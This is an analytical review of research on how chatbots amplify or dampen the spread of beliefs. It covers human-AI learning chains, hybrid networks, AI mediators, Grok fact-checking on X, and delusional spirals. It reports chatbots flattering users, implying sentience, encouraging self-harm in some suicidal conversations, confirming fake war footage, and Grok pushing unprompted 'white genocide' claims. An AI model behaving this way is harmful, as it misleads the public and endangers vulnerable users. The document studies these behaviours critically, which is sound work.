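Nearly all chatbot experiments end before participants can influence anyone else, so they measure only the first step of a cascade. A ten-point shift in one person would grow to about 11 points in total at a loop gain of 0.1 and to 100 at a gain of 0.9, but a study of only the conversation would measure ten points in both cases.

Some researchers have studied the later steps of a cascade. In transmission chains, each group learns from the previous group's answers. In network experiments, people and AI agents respond to their neighbours over several rounds. In other experiments, an AI mediator collects people's views and writes a statement for the whole group.

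### Chains of learners

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how judgments pass from people to an AI and back to people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65.3% of new sets.

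Next, 50 other people judged faces, saw the model's answer each time and could then change their own. Even their first answers, before they saw the model's, drifted toward "more sad". They chose it 49.9% of the time before working with the model, 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

One trip around the loop thus doubled the bias, from 3.1 points in the first group to an average of 6.3 points in the last. When people took the model's place in the chain, the last group's bias was only 1.5 points, not significantly more than before that group saw anyone else's answers. It is unclear whether the bias would have kept doubling, because Glickman and Sharot did not train another model on the last group's answers.

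In two further versions, they misled people about whose answers they were seeing.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | Rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | An AI's | 6.4 |
| The model's | A person's | 3.9 |
| A person's | An AI's | 2.5 |
| A person's | A person's | 0.9 (not significant) |

Both the answers and the label mattered. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model but only 11% of disagreements with a person. The 11% rose to 32% when they were told that the person was an AI. Debunking chatbots, by contrast, remained effective when people took them for human, probably because those chatbots gave arguments that people could judge for themselves. Here people saw an answer without arguments and could judge it only by its source.

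The model exaggerated the bias because only 63% of the first group's answers were correct. A model trained to make few errors can do so by choosing the more common answer whenever it can't tell which is right. After training on random answers of which 53% were "more sad", the model chose "more sad" every time. After training on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. Chatbots learn in a more complicated way, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

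An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect in another task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, although they still answered before seeing its estimate. When people worked with an algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their own overestimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

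People can also keep using a strategy discovered by a machine after the machine is gone. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,155 people solved puzzles, earning points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy, which people rarely tried, was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the strategy through practice. Later players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing alone.

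In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of them it lasted to the final generation. The mixed populations led by 405 points in the first generation after the machines and by 229 points three generations later, so they kept about 83% of their lead from each generation to the next on average. Scores probably made this learning possible, since 87% of learners chose the best performer available, but someone deciding which friend to believe about a vaccine has no such score.

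### Networks with AI members

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, followed opinions through a five-by-five grid. Each position started with a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, and a slight majority of the statements were affirmative. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) had used the same kind of grid to follow stories.

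Each participant took one position in the network and saw three to five statements from it and its neighbours. They chose the one that the group would most likely agree with, then rewrote it to reflect the group's views. Their version replaced the old statement, and a new participant took over the position. There were eight rounds. The all-human network had 200 people, and the mixed one had 100 people and a version of Grok in equal shares.

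A language model coded each statement as yes (1), no (−1) or neutral (0). The researchers measured polarization as the variance of these numbers, which starts near 1 and reaches 0 when all the statements agree.

| Network | Runs | Final polarization | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half Grok | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

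The mixed network ended up the least polarized, but this is very weak evidence that mixing people and AI reduces polarization. The all-human and mixed networks each ran only once, and the difference between them was smaller than the standard deviation among Grok-only networks with identical instructions, which the published effect size implies was about 0.29. Gaubert and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan more runs and more questions.

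Lower polarization does not necessarily mean that a cascade was dampened. In the mixed network, statements denying the link disappeared, leaving only affirmative and neutral ones. The variance fell because the side with a slight initial lead ended up with no opposition, which looks more like amplification. The instructions also encouraged convergence by asking what the group would accept. Grok-only networks ended with a polarization of 0.36 under those instructions, but 0.57 under instructions to express their own opinions.

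The share of AI members in a group may matter too. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, they were paired at random and saw their partner's description after giving their own. Compared with all-human groups, the final descriptions were 8% more similar when one member in eight was an AI, 23% less similar at one in three, 15% less similar at one in two, and 4% more similar at three in four.

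Groups with few agents settled on everyday comparisons, such as a rabbit, while groups made up mostly of agents listed triangles and squares. The agents ran on the same model, so their descriptions were similar from the start, and the agents changed them less than people did. Even when only one in three members was an agent, agents supplied 61% of the words in the final vocabulary. People at first resisted phrases they thought came from an AI, but gradually accepted them as those phrases became the norm.

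When one in three group members was an AI agent, instructing the agents to keep their own wording weakened agreement by another 10%. Replacing the model with a smaller one removed the disruption. These results come from few agents (only three in the groups where one in eight members was an agent), so the exact proportions at which agreement breaks down and recovers are uncertain.

AI agents can be less persuasive than people. In *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025) had students and agents based on GPT-4 and Llama 2 debate in pairs about which diet best combines nutrition and climate protection. The students did not know that some players were AI. They changed their minds after 3% of conversations with agents, compared with 13% of conversations in all-human games. The agents changed their opinions after 32% of conversations with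 students. Agents that are easily persuaded but rarely persuade others would weaken a cascade among people, because they would pass on few of the opinions they adopt.

Even so, seeing an AI accept an argument can influence people. In Sasaki (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, a person and an AI listened to the same persuader. People's attitudes changed more when the AI accepted the argument, and an AI that resisted suppressed the change. A chatbot's public agreement with a user could therefore act like an early choice in an information cascade, even if the chatbot adds no argument of its own.

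### AI as a mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the software selected the likely winner of a ranked vote. The members voted on several statements selected this way and criticized the winner, which the system then revised.

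Groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of the group on each side, rose by about eight percentage points. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so exposure to other views cannot explain the result. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the mediator may not have to be an AI.

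The process increased agreement partly by enlarging majorities, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while minorities grew in 20% to 26%. The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, more than minorities' average 29% share of their groups. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group with a mistaken majority could end up more united around a false belief.

Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. They found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. They found no significant link between the slant of the statements and these shifts, which is some evidence that bias in the model didn't cause them. Even a slight slant would matter more if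 many groups shared a mediator.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities, and AI facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. The study was not a direct replication of the earlier work, because its groups talked in real time instead of submitting private opinions.

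An AI that seeks common ground may push a group further in the direction it already leans. In *Consensus or Diversity*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested two AI facilitators on 16 students discussing Dutch climate policy. One looked for common ground, and the other used a national survey to introduce viewpoints missing from the discussion. Fewer students moved further in their group's initial direction when the AI added missing viewpoints than when it looked for common ground. The pilot was far too small to settle the question and had no group without AI. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot can add arguments to a discussion even when people know it is an AI.

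### Position and independent information

A mediator has a central position because everyone's views pass through it. The clearest experimental evidence that position matters predates modern chatbots. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player had to choose one of three colours so that no two neighbours matched, but could see only their own neighbours. Groups often got stuck with a conflict remaining because no player could improve their own situation.

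In some networks, simple bots replaced three of the people. They chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbours, but some versions chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions reduced the median solution time from 232 seconds to 103. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position helped significantly, so this result (p = 0.015) calls for some caution, but a further experiment with 340 people who knew about the bots produced similar times.

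The benefit also reached pairs of people who had no direct connection to a bot, because the bots' neighbours began to play differently with others. Bots in the same central positions but with no randomness made deadlocks last longer. A little disagreement from a well-connected source can free a group that is stuck, just as new public information can break an information cascade. Random colour choices do no harm in this game, but a chatbot that made random claims would mislead people. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) proposes testing current AI by putting people and AI agents in the same network position in different runs.

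Several AI members may add little independent information to a group, however central they are. Spiro found that three leading models all overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. At the error correlation in that study, ten equally accurate models provide as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 provide as much information as 3.6 independent people. A person who treats ten agreeing agents as ten independent sources will therefore be far too confident. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) likewise found in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* that groups of AI models gained from deliberation only if the models differed.

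The transmission chains probably had opposite results because the machines learned from different sources. Glickman and Sharot's image model learned from people's answers and returned their bias in a stronger form. Brinkmann and colleagues' machines learned from the puzzles themselves, so people could learn something new from them and see from the scores that it worked. Chatbots learn largely from what people have written, but some can also search for evidence or do calculations. They are more likely to amplify a popular mistake when they only repeat common opinion, and more likely to correct it when they supply evidence that people lack and can check.

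## Online discussion and chatbot use since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. If chatbots change how beliefs spread, signs of this should have appeared since then in public forums, in people's messages to chatbots, and in threads where chatbots reply publicly. These records cover far more people than any experiment. But people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, rather than being assigned at random, and elections and wars happened over the same years, so it is harder to tell what chatbots caused.

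### Political arguments on Reddit

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They compared comments from the three months before ChatGPT's release with those from the three months after. Because political talk may vary with the seasons, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. The sample contained 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

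To measure political slant, the researchers counted phrases that Democrats and Republicans in Congress used at different rates in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "gas prices" as conservative. Each comment received a score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The researchers then classed each commenter as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning based on their average score from June to November 2021.

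After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0030 points to the left compared with the year before, and conservative-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0026 points to the right. These shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and neutral authors' comments barely moved. Wang and colleagues calculate that such a shift would carry the median comment on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. That figure makes the change sound larger than it is, because at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so a comment that moves very slightly passes many others.

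Comments also became more civil. A hostility score, based on how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on both sides. A toxicity score fell by less than 0.01. Anger, fear, sadness and surprise changed little. If ChatGPT caused these changes, it slightly amplified ideological polarization while dampening hostility.

### Replies that echo the post

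Reddit does not record which comments people wrote with AI, so the researchers looked for indirect signs: long comments, passive verbs, wording that an older language model finds predictable, and a low "human" score from a detector that OpenAI published in 2019. For part of the analysis, they labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest human scores as AI-assisted.

These AI-assisted comments leaned towards the post they answered. Liberal-leaning authors' comments were more liberal than usual when they replied to another liberal, and more moderate than usual when they replied to a conservative. The first effect was stronger, so the two sides moved apart overall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, since a chatbot drafting a reply to a post tends to affirm what the post says.

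The ideological shift was nearly four times as large among the less active 90% of authors as among the most active 10%. The less active authors also showed stronger signs of AI use, which would explain the difference. Hostility, by contrast, fell about three times as much among the most active authors as among the rest, and it fell even in comments that the detector classified as human-written. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the forum and that frequent commenters adapted to it. This would be a calming form of emotional contagion from AI text to people.

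The detector's scores are weak evidence for this account because it evidently misclassifies a great deal of human writing as machine-written. One commenter openly pasted in ChatGPT's advice to Republicans who could not agree on a Speaker of the House, and the detector gave that text a 13% probability of being human. But the median comment in the whole sample scored only about 17%, and a quarter scored below 1%, although three of the four periods compared came before ChatGPT existed.

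Counting phrases is also a poor way to detect agreement. Someone who attacks a post about "illegal immigrants" will probably repeat the phrase and so receive a more conservative score. Long replies leave more room for such repetition, and the comments labelled AI-assisted are longer than the rest. The researchers' slant score correlated positively with each of seven machine-learning measures of political slant, but the strongest correlation was only about 0.03.

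### Whether ChatGPT caused the change

The source of the outward shift is the more serious problem. Adding up the published estimates gives each side's average slant in all four periods, relative to autumn 2021.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Change in the distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
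| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

The two sides moved closer together in the winter of 2021–22 and then stayed about the same distance apart, even after ChatGPT's release. The study finds an outward shift only because the sides did not converge again the following winter.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones, is a more likely explanation than ChatGPT preventing a convergence that happens every winter. The autumn of 2021 falls within the months that the researchers used to sort authors. If a person who rarely uses partisan phrases mentioned gas prices twice that autumn, the method could class them as conservative-leaning partly because of those comments. When such people write as usual in the following months, the conservative group seems to drift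 towards the centre. The winter of 2022–23 has no such drift, because both periods in that comparison fall outside the sorting months. Subtracting the first winter's change from the second's then produces an outward shift even if ChatGPT changed nothing.

This would also explain why the shift was largest among people who seldom commented, since one chance phrase affects a short record more. The evidence that these people had started using ChatGPT has a similar weakness. Their comments were about three words longer than the previous year's pattern predicted, but the comments' length hardly changed during the winter of 2022–23, and their human scores rose slightly.

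Wang and colleagues tested their result by repeating the analysis with false release dates for ChatGPT. In the table, a minus sign means a move to the left.

| Assumed release date | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Actual date, November 30, 2022 | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
| One year earlier | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| Midterm elections, November 8, 2022 | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

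The two sides did not both move outwards on any of the false dates, and the researchers conclude that neither the midterms nor a longer trend explains their finding. The test does count against the midterms as an explanation. But a false date should produce an effect close to zero, and two of them produced effects about as large as the real date did, in the opposite direction.

Regression to the mean predicts this pattern. Moving the date by six months or a year puts the sorting months in a different part of the comparison, which reverses the sign of the error. In the midterm test, the comparison year lies entirely within the sorting months, so the error mostly disappears. The one-year test also includes the winter of 2020–21, when the two sides hardly moved, so the convergence does not seem to be seasonal. Sorting authors by comments from before September 2021 would show whether regression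 to the mean is the cause. Until then, the study is poor evidence that ChatGPT pushed Reddit's users apart.

The fall in hostility is more credible, because it happened during the winter of 2022–23 and there was no similar fall the year before. But its cause is uncertain. The midterm campaign ended three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and people may have become less hostile once the vote was over. This would also explain why civility improved among people who showed little sign of using AI. The researchers report tests with false dates only for slant, not for hostility or toxicity.

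### What people ask ChatGPT about

Qiu and colleagues searched for a feedback loop in people's messages to ChatGPT. In their theory of lock-in, models learn from users whom earlier models have influenced. If this is happening, the range of ideas in those messages should shrink over time. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on an independent website over about a year.

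A language model extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations, and software arranged them in a tree, with general ideas near the trunk and specific ones at the tips. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, the researchers repeatedly picked two concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. The less related the concepts are, the larger this branch is, and for unrelated concepts it can be the whole tree. The diversity score runs from 0, if everyone mentions the same concept, to 1, if all the concepts are unrelated.

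Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, so people's interests did not narrow across the board. The evidence for a feedback loop comes from what happened after the website switched to a new version of a model. Three switches had enough data to study, and the trend in diversity turned downwards after each.

The study uses a regression kink design, which tests for a sudden change in the slope of a trend at a known date. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who visits the site, should change the slope slowly, so a sudden change on the day of a switch suggests that the new model caused it. However, a news event or the start of a school term can also change the slope suddenly, and three dates are too few to average out such coincidences. Results for one of the GPT-3.5 switches also varied with the measure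 of diversity.

Even if the new versions caused the bends, a feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human text. If it declined more political questions, for example, people might stop asking them. Diversity of subject matter also differs from diversity of opinion, since two people can ask about abortion and hold opposite views.

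A further analysis of the most active 1% of users controlled for user identity. All six versions of the diversity measure fell after the switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main version was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They propose a randomized experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers, as other researchers have done with social media feeds.

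### Chatbots as public fact-checkers

Since March 2025, users of X have been able to tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok or a similar account run by the AI search company Perplexity. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on X.

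People often doubt things that are true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 for Grok to check posts on X. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. A chatbot in this role can therefore stop the spread of mistaken disbelief as well as of false rumours. In Community Notes, X's other correction system, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and a note appears once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This system cannot counter mistaken disbelief in the same way, because its rules do not let a note appear if it confirms that a post is accurate. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a visible note of any kind.

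Those verdicts are Grok's own, and only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. When Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models check a sample, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones that it could resolve. In revised figures from Renault and his colleagues, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts, about as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%). Many of the posts were therefore probably hard to classify.

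*@Grok Is This True?* also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. However, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an earlier experiment in which people who saw an AI's verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the AI correctly identified 90% of the false ones. They also lost confidence in true headlines that the AI had wrongly called false.

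People who asked Grok for fact-checks were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. In the experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks that carried Grok's name, but not to those that carried Perplexity's. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated and opposite ratings to 13.6%. The mathematical models in which everybody shares one chatbot predict that people's beliefs will converge, but that prediction no longer follows if each party trusts its own chatbot.

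### Breaking news

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines Grok's responses to an AI-generated video of a ruined airport in Tel Aviv, which received more than 6.8 million views on X in June 2025. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 answers. In 31% of its answers before a Community Note appeared on the post, Grok said the video showed damage at the airport. It sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, so people who wanted to believe the video could find an answer to quote.

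Grok began citing the note about a minute after the earliest sign of the note and cited it 67 times when calling the video fake, although a few replies still called the video real. In this case, volunteers supplied the evidence and the chatbot repeated it. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about another rumour, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and found that Grok consistently replied that it could not verify the claim.

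Asking a second chatbot may not help. During the same conflict, a false story circulated that China had flown military aid to Iran. NewsGuard found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed it, and that six of eleven leading chatbots repeated it six days after it first appeared online.

Similar problems arose when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes a flood of fake war footage, which some users posted to earn money from views, while use of X reached record levels. But Grok also passed on good evidence. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined how often Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Citations rose from three on the day before the war to 214 two days later, and reached 560 in 17 languages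 by the ceasefire on April 8.

Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, that killed 165 people. Posts claimed that footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeated its findings to people who asked. Here a chatbot clearly defended a true report. But ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its count does not show how often Grok was right during the war.

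Access to such work seems to matter a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models, tested on more than 6,000 political claims, gave better verdicts when they were given selected evidence. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims even after it had published corrections. In the test that Huo reported the same month, chatbots passed on foreign propaganda uncritically less often than search engines did. The two tests used different claims, and neither gives a general accuracy rate.

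A chatbot's public replies also depend on whoever controls its instructions. In 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who hadn't asked about it. Its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification", AFP reported.

### Whether public replies slow a rumour

No study seems to have measured whether a rumour spreads less after Grok contradicts it, or more after Grok confirms it. The closest evidence concerns timing and reach. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Grok typically answered within three minutes, but people who wanted a post verified asked a median of six hours after it went up. That was still much sooner than the first visible Community Note, which took a median of 21 hours.

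Few people saw the answers. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. At that rate, Grok's 312 answers about the airport video would have had about 14,000 views, or 0.2% of the video's audience. Replies under a popular post probably get more views, and a few reach very large audiences, but most inform only the person who asked. A rumour with a loop gain of 1.2 starts to die out only when about one in six people who would have shared it decide not to. Grok's replies probably reach too few of them for that, unless the people who ask are also the most likely to share.

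Grok could even help rumours spread if it draws volunteers away from Community Notes, which appear on the post itself. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. However, a projection from three earlier months cannot separate the effect of Grok's arrival from the effects of other changes at X. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note. That does not rule out a general loss of volunteers, which would affect all posts alike.

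AI now also writes some Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers make the system faster and increase the number of helpful notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Unlike Grok's replies, these notes must pass a human check before they are shown to everyone who sees the post.

Corrections through a chatbot may also provoke less anger. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 made through Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Personal attacks followed 72% of the human corrections and none of Grok's. The sample is small, and people who use Grok may differ from those who write their own corrections. If the difference is real, people who stay silent for fear of abuse might be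 more willing to challenge false claims this way.

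## Chat logs, case records and surveys of emotional and delusional spirals

Anyone can count Grok's public replies, but the most serious reported harms have happened in private conversations, which leave no public record. To study these conversations, researchers rely on logs that users hand over, doctors' notes, surveys, and companies' estimates about their own customers. These sources leave little doubt that some people have lost touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, and weaker still about whether it spreads from person to person.

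### Logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some had answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model best known for flattery. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories (about faster-than-light travel, for example), nine discussed whether the AI was sentient, and one died by suicide.

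The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing one thing a message might contain. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, giving it the three previous messages as well. On 560 messages that the researchers also coded by hand, the model matched their majority judgment 78% of the time.

| What the message did | Share |
|---|---|
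| Chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gave a reflective summary of what the user had written | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues count reflective summaries as sycophancy, but good therapists give them too. The problem was that after restating a user's idea, the chatbots often extended it and told the user that it was unique and would have enormous consequences. The user's next message could then start from the enlarged version.

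Affection may also have prolonged the conversations. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who have fallen in love with a chatbot would probably keep talking to it anyway.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts. The software's labels for violent messages were also unreliable, as the researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 user messages it flagged.

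We can't tell from these numbers how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and dropped logs without signs of delusion.

The sample also has no comparison group. If chatbots ascribe grand significance to all users' ideas in 37.5% of messages, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people spiralled. Flattery would be a much more likely cause if the figure for other users were 2%. Coding the logs of equally heavy users who came to no harm would help to settle this.

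### How common spirals are

Companies can search all their users' conversations, but they have to rely on software to recognize rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warns that some of these are false alarms. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the software flags that user and six others who don't. The estimate would be 0.07%, but six of the seven flagged users would be false alarms. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since people develop psychosis without using a chatbot.

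*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which counts conversations instead of people, found evidence that the AI had actually distorted the user's view of reality in 0.048% of real conversations. The share of users affected depends on how those conversations cluster. Users who have 500 conversations a year would have 0.24 of these on average. If they were spread at random, about one user in five would have at least one each year. If each affected user had 50 a year, only one user in 200 would be affected. Clustering seems likely, because the 19 people in the chat-log study had about 250 conversations each.

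Medical records come closer to measuring harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI among patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the notes to see what part AI had played. In 28 cases, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, a similar search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark found 38 for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, a category that includes harms other than psychosis.

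| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, in one week | 0.07% |
| Conversations in which an AI apparently distorted the user's view of reality | 0.048% |
| Tennessee patients whose psychosis chatbot use apparently worsened, over 40 months | 0.013% |
| Danish patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, over nearly three years | about 0.07% |

OpenAI's estimate covers symptoms in all users, whatever the cause, while the estimate by Bergson and colleagues covers documented harm in people already receiving care. The two therefore measure different things, though Bergson and colleagues describe them as converging. The clinical figure is the better guide to harm, but it is probably too low for these patients because it misses those whose doctors never asked about chatbots. It also can't be applied directly to the general public. Severe spirals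 look rare, but a rate of one in 10,000 among a billion users would be 100,000 people.

In the Tennessee records, the researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and as the trigger of new ones in only three. In six others, the AI itself had become the subject of the delusion. Yet 17 of the patients were in their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in a first episode are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot that confirms a frightening explanation may do the most damage at this stage.

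Twenty-four of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period came after that date, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The difference is suggestive, but chatbot use was growing and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about it, which could account for many of the eight extra cases.

The chatbot's role is hard to isolate in case reports. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several. The review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs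 with their treatment records (*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*), which could at least show whether the symptoms or the chatbot's encouragement came first.

### Emotional support and human company

Far more people turn to chatbots for comfort than experience psychosis. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on international surveys, reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly and 15% do so daily. In a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries, more than six in ten sought mental health advice from AI, and 45% were dissatisfied with what they got (Euronews, 2026). But Anthropic classed only 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional (cited by Moore and colleagues). These figures are compatible if many people seek comfort occasionally but use chatbots mostly for other things.

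Such conversations can help. Moore and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a control group on a waiting list. The trial did not test whether the chatbot works as well as a therapist.

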